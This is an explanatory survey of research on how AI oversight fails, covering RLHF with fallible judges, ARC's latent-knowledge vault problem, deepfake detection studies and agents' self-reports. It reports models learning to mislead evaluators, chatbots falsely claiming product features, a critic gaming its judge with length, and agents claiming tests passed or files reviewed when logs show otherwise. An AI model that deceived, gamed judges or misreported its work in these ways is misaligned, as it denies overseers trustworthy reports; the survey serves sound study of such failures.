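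In Lang and colleagues' own test, which also used an artificial judge, uncorrected RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, and the corrected version found it in three. The corrected version failed in the fourth because of ambiguity. One of the other three settings was also ambiguous in theory, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

Nobody could write down a real judge's beliefs about every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as "the program works" or "the agent hid an error". They prove that feedback identifies the true return if the judge's beliefs about the available observations, suitably combined, can reproduce every combination of features that can occur. This approach also covers a judge who sees everything but cannot assess it, like someone reading a proof that is too hard for them. To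 get the beliefs in practice, they make a preliminary proposal to adapt a large AI model to represent them.

Li and colleagues doubt that beliefs specified by hand will carry over to open-ended agent work, and they try to show the evaluator more instead. A second model reads the full record of what the agent did and looks for deception, a verifier checks its accusations, and the agent loses reward for each one the verifier confirms. They prove that the agent does better by being honest if the penalties outweigh the gains from deceiving and the verifier's errors stay below half of what is at stake in a verdict. In tests on models with four to eight billion parameters, the method reduced deception more than the alternatives they tried, but it requires a full and genuine record.

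### When the AI writes the observations

In Lang and colleagues' model, the observations depend only on the state of the world and not directly on what the AI does. They deliberately leave out cases like their example of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that the assets are growing.

This case is harder because an agent that writes its own report can describe any outcome in the most reassuring words. In the installation, the agent can only choose between commands, and each command has a fixed effect on the log. If the agent writes "installed and tested" every time, and the judge believes this with probability 0.99, every run looks worth 4.91 regardless of what happened. The report then carries no information, like the CT images from the system that erased every bleed.

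The repair also gets harder. The theorem applies again if the report is counted as part of the state, but the developer then needs to know what the judge would believe after reading any text the AI might write, including kinds of text that nobody has seen yet. What a given text actually indicates also depends on the AI's policy, which keeps changing during training.

### The vault and its two reporters

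In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems honest, described an extreme version of this problem in its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what a plan would do and generates the video that the vault's camera would record. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if it shows the diamond still there at the end.

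If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera still shows a diamond. A good enough predictor would foresee the tampering, since it has to work out what will happen in the vault to predict the video correctly. The people see only the video, so the diamond's absence is latent knowledge, a fact the model represents internally but its visible output does not reveal.

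A possible remedy is to train a second part, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state. People label the cases they understand, and training rewards the reporter for matching the labels. But two different kinds of reporter would match them. ARC calls one the direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into a true answer. The other is the human simulator, which computes what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

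| In the vault | On the video | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No diamond | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| No diamond | Diamond | Yes, by mistake | No | Yes |

The two reporters get the same score if people labelled every training case correctly. If the data also include cases of the third kind, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

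Training may not favour the truthful reporter, because that reporter may not be the simpler one to learn. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement from early 2022, lists reasons why. One is that the predictor may represent the world in terms so unlike ours that translation becomes extremely complicated. A reader's summary below the announcement gives the example of a predictor that represents the world as subatomic particles, so that a truthful reporter would have to find the diamond among billions of them. Predicting what a person would conclude from a video could be much easier.

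Another idea is to have a person run the vault in training, try to fool the other people, and then label each case truthfully. This supplies correct labels for some of the cases in the table's last row. But a reporter could fit these labels by simulating a better-informed person, and it would still give wrong answers about tricks that no person could think of. ARC adds that undetectable tampering may look nothing like the kinds people have caught, and that there may be no later check that reveals it.

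ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for training strategies that survived its counterexamples. It suspected that better data alone would not be enough, and that a solution would have to "open up the black box" and use the model's internal structure. Researchers have since worked on extracting what models know, and on keeping some sensors out of training to use as a check.

The argument is about the worst case, and ARC says such situations "may or may not come up in practice". It shows that either reporter could fit the labels, but not which one training would produce. Finding that out requires experiments, and those done so far involve much simpler cases than the diamond example.

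### Models trained against fallible judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program.

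Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were correct. The evaluators also got worse at spotting errors. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
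| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

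These evaluators could see the whole answer and the whole passage but lacked time, so the experiment fits Lang and Forré's broader version of the model better than the original. The models were also small, and the programming reward depended only on passing two easy tests, which tends to encourage programs that do little more than pass such tests. But the programs also fooled people who wrote their own tests.

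*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot to advise shoppers about products whose features only the chatbot could see. Another language model played the shopper and rated the conversation before finding out how the purchase turned out. As training went on, the shopper's satisfaction rose, but the true value of the purchases fell below zero, the score for buying nothing.

As a remedy, the researchers let the judge see a simulated outcome before giving a rating. They then compared a chatbot trained with this hindsight to an ordinary one in a study with 200 people, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Right after the conversation the ratings were almost the same, 3.74 for the ordinary chatbot and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned what they had bought, the ordinary chatbot's rating fell to 2.65 and the other's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret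 rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64 per cent for the ordinary chatbot and 23 per cent for the one trained with hindsight.

This simple change works well because the judge learns the outcome in a way that the chatbot's words don't affect. The method suits shopping because a buyer eventually learns whether a television has the right resolution. Waiting for the outcome would not help in ARC's vault, where the camera itself may be wrong.

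*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the chatbot had lost track of the facts or had just stopped reporting them. The study varied the information the chatbot had about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the chatbot claimed the feature was there 11.8 per cent of the time before RLHF and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the chatbot had no information either way, such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent.

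Given these numbers, the chatbot's "yes" was much less useful to a shopper after RLHF. Suppose a product was equally likely to have the feature or lack it, excluding the unknown cases. Before RLHF, a "yes" raised the chance that the product had the feature from 50 to 88 per cent. After RLHF, a "yes" raised it only to 59 per cent.

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs had changed much less than its claims, so the researchers conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about what was true. This measure of belief is rough, and a shopping assistant is very different from ARC's vault. Still, the model moved, as ARC feared, towards answers that please the listener and away from what it represents as true.

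Experiments from 2026 use more capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a fixed, weaker Gemini model, standing in for a supervisor less able than the AI it supervises. The trained model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The team could see this only because the problems had known answers, and a developer without those answers would have seen only the rising reward.

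Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on the correct answers. But the critic also had to persuade the same judge, and in early runs without a word limit it learned to write at great length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

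*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finished products behave like this. It gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, sets of files to review and compared their final reports with logs of what they had opened. Reading one distinctive line was enough to count as covering a file, yet the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9 per cent of runs. In four out of five of those runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file.

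The study measures behaviour after training, so it cannot show that rewards for good-looking reports caused the problem, though Lang and colleagues' model would predict that they did. It does show how little an overseer can learn from the reports alone. The agents admitted a gap in 152 of the 1,140 runs. They admitted none in the other 988, but 622 of those reviews were incomplete.

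## Can people tell real recordings from synthetic ones?

An overseer who doubts a written report can ask for a recording, such as warehouse camera footage, a photograph of a finished repair, or a phone call from the manager who supposedly approved the work. Generative models can now fabricate all three, so the recording helps only if the overseer can recognise a fake. The experiments below measured how often people can. They used the kinds of fakes that fraudsters and propagandists make. None involved an AI system forging evidence about its own conduct, but detecting such a forgery is much the same task.

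### Five seconds of a person talking

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) started with 271 real clips of one person speaking in a studio, at an official event or straight to the camera. An AI model described each clip, and seven video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, produced 2,420 synthetic counterparts from these descriptions or from the first frame of the real clip. Every clip is five seconds long and silent.

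An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. In each session they judged 30 clips and could replay each one up to ten times. Half the clips were fake, but nobody told the volunteers the proportion. The clips came from the new set and two others, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, whose fakes mostly alter or animate a face instead of generating the whole scene. The volunteers recognised 52.6 per cent of the fakes in the new set, compared with 74.5 per cent in CelebDF++ and 69.8 per cent in DeepSpeak v2. Their accuracy on real clips was similar across the three sets, at 76.0, 75.5 and 72.8 per cent respectively.

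Shykula and colleagues describe the students' 52.6 per cent detection rate for fake clips as near chance, which slightly understates how well they did. Someone tossing a coin would also call about half of the real clips fake. The students did so for only 24 per cent of them, so they evidently noticed signs of fakery in many of the fake clips.

How often viewers spotted synthetic clips depended on the generator. They recognised 76.5 per cent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 as fake, but only 25.2 per cent of those that a small open model, LTX 2.3, made from a real first frame. They called real clips fake at almost exactly the same rate, so these viewers could not tell the LTX clips from real footage.

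### Detectors that learned from older fakes

Most automated detectors failed on the same clips. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and random guessing scores 50 per cent. The detector DFD-FCG scored 94.3 on CelebDF++ and 49.8 on the new clips. The best of the nine detectors fell from 89.9 to 69.7. Another scored 13.6 on the Grok clips, which means it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real clip.

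All nine detectors had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on clips from a single modern generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, it scored at least 93.1 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. But its score on a fourth, Kling 3.0, stayed at about 70, and retraining on LTX clips instead lowered its average score. Newer training data can help, but a developer can't easily predict which data will help against the next generator.

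Detectors did comparatively well on the LTX clips that fooled the students, and the best scored 83.8. The software apparently detects traces that people can't see.

### What one verdict is worth

Suppose that 10 per cent of the clips an overseer receives are fake, and that the overseer performs like these students. Of 1,000 clips, 100 are fake and 900 are real. The overseer calls 53 of the fakes and 216 of the real clips fake, so most of the clips they reject are genuine:

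$$P(\text{fake}\mid\text{verdict “fake”})=\frac{0.1\times0.526}{0.1\times0.526+0.9\times0.240}\approx 0.20$$

When a person judges a clip to be real, the probability that it is fake falls from 10 per cent to about 6.5 per cent, because 47 of the 731 clips judged real are fakes. Even with the easier CelebDF++ fakes, judging a clip to be fake would raise that probability only to about 25 per cent.

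Whether this should change what the overseer does depends on how bad it is to act on a fake compared with ignoring a genuine clip. If it is $C$ times as bad, acting is the better choice when the probability of a fake is below $1/(1+C)$. Looking at the clip can change the decision only if this threshold lies between 6.5 and 20 per cent, so $C$ must be between about 4 and 14.

Many decisions fall outside that range. If a clip shows a warehouse robot hitting a worker, the overseer should stop the robot even if the clip looks fake, because a needless stop does far less harm than ignoring a real injury. If a clip shows a manager approving a large transfer, the overseer should wait for other confirmation even if the clip looks real, because paying out on a forgery could be a hundred times worse than delaying a genuine payment.

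The calculation uses error rates from a test in which half the clips were fake. Someone who expects few fakes will probably say "fake" less often, which would reduce both false alarms and correct detections. The rates also depend on the generator, which the forger chooses. With the LTX clips, a verdict of "fake" would leave the probability that a clip is fake unchanged at about 10 per cent.

### Photographs, faces and voices

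Much of the evidence in everyday disputes consists of photographs of objects. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 authentic pictures of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators imitate each one. The 136 lay participants judged 20 pictures each and were right 64.8 per cent of the time. They recognised 93.0 per cent of the fakes from the weakest generator but only 48.5 and 51.0 per cent of those from the two strongest.

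People also rejected 35.8 per cent of the real photographs and 51.3 per cent of the real receipts. In their written reasons for rejecting the receipts, they pointed to creases, warped edges and uneven text, which are normal on cheap thermal paper.

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a University of Florida study, compared students with algorithms and found opposite results for still faces and videos. On still faces, 2,203 students were right 49 per cent of the time and the better algorithm 97 per cent. On ten-second videos, 1,901 students were right 63 per cent of the time and the better algorithm 49 per cent. Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, suggested in the university's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* that video gives the brain more cues.

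That may be so, but the comparison is weak evidence about people and machines in general. The still faces came from StyleGAN2, an older generator, and the winning algorithm was good at finding the traces it leaves. The videos came from a 2020 collection of altered footage that neither video algorithm had trained on, and the better of the two misclassified 86 per cent of the real videos as fake. The video algorithms that the students outperformed were failing on unfamiliar material, much as the detectors in *DF26* did.

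*Synthetic Realities*, by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), compared three ways of making synthetic video. Its 87 participants each judged 36 silent clips of historical, cinematic and natural scenes. They recognised as synthetic 79 per cent of the clips animated from a still image, 49 per cent of those that extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43 per cent of those generated from text alone. They accepted 64 per cent of the real clips as real, but only about 48 per cent of the real nature scenes.

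Voices are a little easier to judge than the newest video. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest listening study so far, gathered 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game. The players recognised 71.2 per cent of the fakes and 64.1 per cent of the real recordings. They recognised 61.3 per cent of the fakes from commercial systems, which a fraudster can easily buy. A detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time, though Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech.

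For an overseer who takes instructions by phone, it matters more whether a voice can pass as a particular person's. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers. Listeners who heard a real voice followed by its clone judged them to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely confused two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just answering "same person" every time. A separate group, asked to tell AI voices from real ones, correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices.

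The table shows the earlier calculation repeated for all these results, again assuming that 10 per cent of the items are fake and that people would make errors at the same rates as in the experiments.

| Material | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | Chance of a fake after "fake" | Chance of a fake after "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking clips (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 76.0% | 20% | 6.5% |
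| Mixed video scenes (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 64% | 15% | 7% |
| Older altered videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 50% | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Still faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 31% | 67% | 9% | 10% |
| Evidence photographs (Tan and colleagues) | 65.4% | 64.2% | 17% | 6% |
| Synthetic voices (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 64.1% | 18% | 5% |
| Cloned voices (Barrington and colleagues) | 60.8% | 67.4% | 17% | 6% |

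### Why the studies disagree

The share of fakes that people recognised ranges from 31 to 71 per cent across studies, but except for still faces, a verdict of "fake" is about equally reliable in all of them. Part of the variation therefore comes from how suspicious the viewers were. A more suspicious viewer catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine items, without being any better at telling them apart. Forcing a choice between "real" and "fake" increases this variation, because unsure viewers have to guess, and their guesses depend on how suspicious they are. When Tan and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, people chose it for 5.4 per cent of the pictures, and most of those pictures were real.

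The choice of material explains much of the remaining difference in results. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz and colleagues found that clips animated from an image were the easiest to recognise as fake, whereas in *DF26* they were generally harder to recognise than clips made from text. But *Synthetic Realities* used a different model for each method and only six clips per method, so its ranking may reflect the models or clips chosen. Shykula and colleagues used three models to make clips from both text and real images, and for two of the models, starting from a real image made the fakes much harder to recognise.

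Results also depend on the real recordings used. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to judge whether 16 scam calls were human or AI. Accuracy was 37.5 per cent, well below chance. The human calls came from two hired speakers reading a script with the "uh"s and pauses written in, and most listeners took five of the eight for AI. With so few listeners and voices, the study is better evidence that people reading a script can sound artificial than that listeners generally do worse than chance.

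People judge recordings more accurately when the recordings are longer and when they include sound. Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues did better with longer and unscripted recordings. Barrington and colleagues also cite work on fabricated political speeches, in which people were right at least 80 per cent of the time with picture and sound together, and less often with sound alone. A silent five-second clip is therefore hard to judge, although security camera clips are often just as short and silent. Recordings that mix real and fake material are harder still. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that most studies of cloned voices find an accuracy of 60 to 80 per cent, but one study of partly synthetic recordings found only 16 per cent.

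Nearly all these participants knew that they were looking for fakes and had no other task, whereas an overseer is usually trying to find out something else, such as whether a delivery arrived or a valve closed. The listeners who compared pairs of voices were closest to an overseer's situation, since nobody had told them that some voices were artificial, and they accepted most of the clones.

### Training, groups and machines

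Practice helps a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game learned the right answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent among those who had played more than fifteen. Accuracy levelled off after about twenty rounds, and some of the gain may come from weaker players giving up. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved performance only slightly. The people judging evidence photographs got no feedback and did not improve over 20 pictures. For receipts, Tan and colleagues recommend teaching people what flaws real photographs have, because the participants were already looking hard for signs of AI.

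Pooling several people's judgements helps much more. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested 200 people and 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos. One set came from YouTube and the other from people filming themselves at home, often on phones. About six people rated each video, and the researchers averaged their ratings, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.

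| Judge | YouTube videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Several people | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| All detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors together | 94.1% | 92.4% |

If errors were equally likely on real and fake videos, the group calling a home video fake would raise the chance that it was fake from 10 per cent to about 59 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if one person did. Adding the detectors improved accuracy by five percentage points on the YouTube videos and not at all on the home videos. It also removed the remaining confident mistakes on both sets, because the people and the detectors were never confidently wrong about the same video.

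Most of these fakes were of a kind that individuals could often recognise. Averaging people's judgements cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't help when nobody sees the cue. If seven people voted independently on the LTX clips, each with a 25.2 per cent chance of recognising a clip as fake, the majority would recognise about 7 per cent of them.

The chatbots that Tan and colleagues tested complement people in a different way. Four models from about the end of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, never called a real photograph fake. But they recognised only 44 per cent of the fakes on average, and 5.9 per cent of those from the hardest generator. An overseer would therefore have reason to take notice when one of these models called an image fake, but could infer very little when it did not. Both the people and the models were wrong on 15.2 per cent of the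 images, and combining their verdicts cannot correct those errors.

Groups can also share a bias. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum where members debate whether pictures and videos are real. On 285 posts whose submitters later gave the answer, the forum was right 72.3 per cent of the time. It called 55 real posts AI-generated and missed 24 AI-generated ones. Members mostly argued about how things looked, and they tried to trace the source in only 4 per cent of the comments that gave reasons. Yet tracing the source, or checking a signature or watermark where one exists, doesn't depend on how convincing the picture is.

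### Doubt about genuine recordings

Forum users became more likely to mistake real posts for AI over the year. Müller and Choong report a similar shift among listeners. Between the 2021 version of their game and the later one, recognition of fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but recognition of real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. They interpret this as growing distrust. The later game also used newer collections of genuine recordings and far more kinds of fakes, so the change in material may explain part of the drop.

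*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, tested how watching AI-generated videos affects people's trust in later videos. One group watched AI-generated videos that were clearly disclosed as such, and a control group watched videos made by people. Both groups, 100 participants in total, then watched videos made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic, less confidence in their own judgement and less social connection. Disclosing that the first videos were AI-generated did not prevent this doubt. Participants reported how they felt during a short session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the doubt lasts.

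Just reading about generative AI can also make news less believable, as Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found in *Echoes of Doubt*.

Someone caught on a genuine recording can exploit this doubt by claiming the recording is fake, a tactic often called the liar's dividend. Postiglione and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both warn of it. For example, an operator whose robot injured somebody could dismiss real footage of the injury as fake, without having to forge anything. About one in four students called a typical genuine clip in *DF26* fake before anybody had given them a reason to doubt it.

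Some of this doubt is reasonable, which makes it hard to dispel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of robots have a serious fault, and that a fault produces incriminating footage half the time. If forged incriminating clips turn up for only 1 in 10,000 robots without a serious fault, a robot shown in a genuine-looking clip has a 98 per cent chance of being faulty. If forging gets easier and such clips turn up for 1 in 100 fault-free robots, that chance falls to 34 per cent. A genuine recording of a real fault therefore becomes much weaker evidence, even if the overseer reasons perfectly.

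## What is lost when AI selects and summarises the evidence?

Genuine recordings can still mislead an overseer if they were selected to look good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a warehouse robot has a faulty collision sensor. A faulty robot has a near miss in 30 per cent of one-minute clips, and a working robot in 2 per cent. The overseer watches three clips and sees no near miss. If the clips were drawn at random, the chance of a fault falls to 3.9 per cent, because a faulty robot would give three clean clips only about a third of the time. If software instead picked the three cleanest clips out of ten, the chance of a fault stays at about 10 per cent, because even a faulty robot has at least three clean clips in ten 99.8 per cent of the time. A perfect detector of fakes would not reveal the problem, because all the clips are authentic.

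### How a true record misleads

Software can hide a case by ranking it low. A reviewer who has time for only the first 40 of 400 ranked cases never sees the other 360, so the ranking in effect discards them. Order also matters within a summary. "The agent deleted the backup and the migration failed" and "the migration failed and the agent deleted the backup" describe the same two events, but only the first suggests that the deletion caused the failure.

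The wording of a question limits what the answer can reveal. If software prompts a radiologist to say whether a scan has changed since last month, the radiologist may correctly answer no even though both scans show the same tumour. Summaries also tend to leave out uncertainty. A program may assign a 90 per cent probability to each of ten findings but report them all as plain statements. If the probabilities are accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten findings are true is only about 35 per cent, and the reader can't tell from the summary which ones, if any, are wrong.

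Omissions are harder to notice than fabrications. If an agent's report falsely states that a test passed, the overseer can look for the test. An omission gives the overseer nothing to look up, so they must either know what should be there or search the whole source. Omissions are also easy to explain innocently, since every summary leaves things out. As with the silent installation log, a report that mentions no problems is reassuring only if the agent reliably reports the problems it meets.

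### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, signals that require drivers to stop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the worker answered, but there was no crash.

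The NTSB gives no cause and does not say what the worker saw. Waymo's remote workers can watch live video from a car's outside cameras. The worker may have had a clear view and made a mistake, or had a poor view that hid the stop arms. The four vehicles that had already driven past may also have made the signals seem inactive. These explanations are guesses, and each would call for a different remedy.

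The question combines two matters, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "no" could mean either that it was some other vehicle or that the signals were off. The worker also had no reason to be watching before the question arrived. Waymo explains in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its remote workers only respond to requests and do not monitor cars continuously. About 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. With so few workers per car, the car's software has to determine when to involve a person and what question to send.

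One possible explanation is delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven self-driving companies, collected figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and worker. Average one-way latency ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no such threshold for remote advice.

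The report raises the question of whether the Michigan worker received outdated information. A delay of 150 milliseconds is unlikely to explain the worker's answer, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, and a picture from a fraction of a second earlier would have shown much the same scene. But 150 milliseconds is a median, and Waymo did not give a worst case. The figure also covers only transmission. The whole exchange, including the time a worker takes to look and respond, usually lasts "a matter of seconds".

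All the companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case weakens that assurance, because the car had correctly stopped and the worker's answer was enough to set it moving again.

Later findings have not settled the cause. The local radio station Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* that the NTSB had added an incident from 25 March to the same investigation. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

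The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining a related fault. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its signals. Waymo said it had finished updating the software in November 2025. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says that most of the incidents happened after that. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 of the cars to find out why. It is not yet clear how many of the incidents involved a remote worker's answer.

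Koopman points out that reports of these incidents came mainly from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. Waymo logs every exchange between a car and a remote worker and regularly audits these logs, but if a car passes a bus without contacting a remote worker, there is no exchange to audit.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

A coding agent usually ends its work with a report on what it did, and the developer often reads little else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,115 real sessions, in which the surrounding software, not the agents, recorded each action as it happened. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions.

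They also gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent must have taken. They scored the lists with F1, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls when actions are missing or wrongly added. The average score was 0.20. The model stood in for a human reader, and a developer who knows the project could probably infer more.

Much of this omission is harmless, since nobody needs to know every file an agent opened. But readers can infer very little from how much a report omits about whether the work went badly. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

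The reports also tended to describe the original plan even when the agent had departed from it. Agents abandoned 28 per cent of their planned steps on average. When an agent followed its plan, the sequence of actions in its report was usually closer to the log, but the further it strayed, the more the report resembled the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that this does not show intent, or that the reports were wrong about the outcome. But it does mean that a report is most likely to obscure the departures an overseer might want to question.

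Some of the agents' claims were unsupported. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files, and another reported pushing its changes to a remote server when the log showed no push. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the log for 36, while a language model had accepted 66. The model accepted far too many claims, and the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. The sample was chosen to cover all the model's types of verdict, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents' claims are false.

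The same gap appears in scientific work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 runs of agents doing research tasks and found that many kinds of failure left no trace in the final paper. An agent might describe a method it never ran or report a result its code did not produce. Finding these failures required the logs, code and data files.

An agent can also lose information before it writes its report. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks often summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, that each compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed. Its coding agent, Codex, can now keep separate notes to avoid compressing the same details repeatedly.

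*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 44 failed runs to see whether summaries like these had misled the agents. In one run, the summary recorded "Jennifer Powell: $531.00", which did not match the transactions the agent had looked up, and the agent used that figure in its final sum. An accurate report of the summary would have repeated the mistake.

Newer models can report problems less fully than older ones. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. An overseer who counted only improper actions would conclude that the new models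 were safer and miss the increase in omissions.

Omissions also outnumber fabrications in medical notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians compare AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. They found invented or unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.5 per cent). The notes left out relevant content from 1,712 of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.5 per cent). Fabrications were more often serious (44 per cent, against 17 per cent of omissions), but serious omissions still outnumbered serious fabrications by more than three to one.

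### What reviewers notice

The missing evidence is often in the full record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72 per cent of failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, or about 63 per cent of all failures, no agent acted on it. A person with the log could in principle have found the contradiction, but a person with only a summary would have depended on those same agents to mention it.

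Reading the full record is hard. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found basic logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. A better interface for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. In another study, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details in the AI assistant's output. Interviews with seventeen developers found that they mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. None of these studies compared people who read only a summary with people who read only the source, so they cannot show how many faults a summary causes reviewers to miss.

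Blind people who use AI to describe their surroundings have more experience than most overseers of judging a scene they can't inspect. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind or visually impaired people use automatic captions. When a caption did not fit the rest of a post, the participants tended to trust it and imagine details that would make the two fit. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants were more likely to blame the caption for the mismatch when it stressed the chance of being wrong than when it stressed the chance of being right, even though the two wordings can express the same probability.

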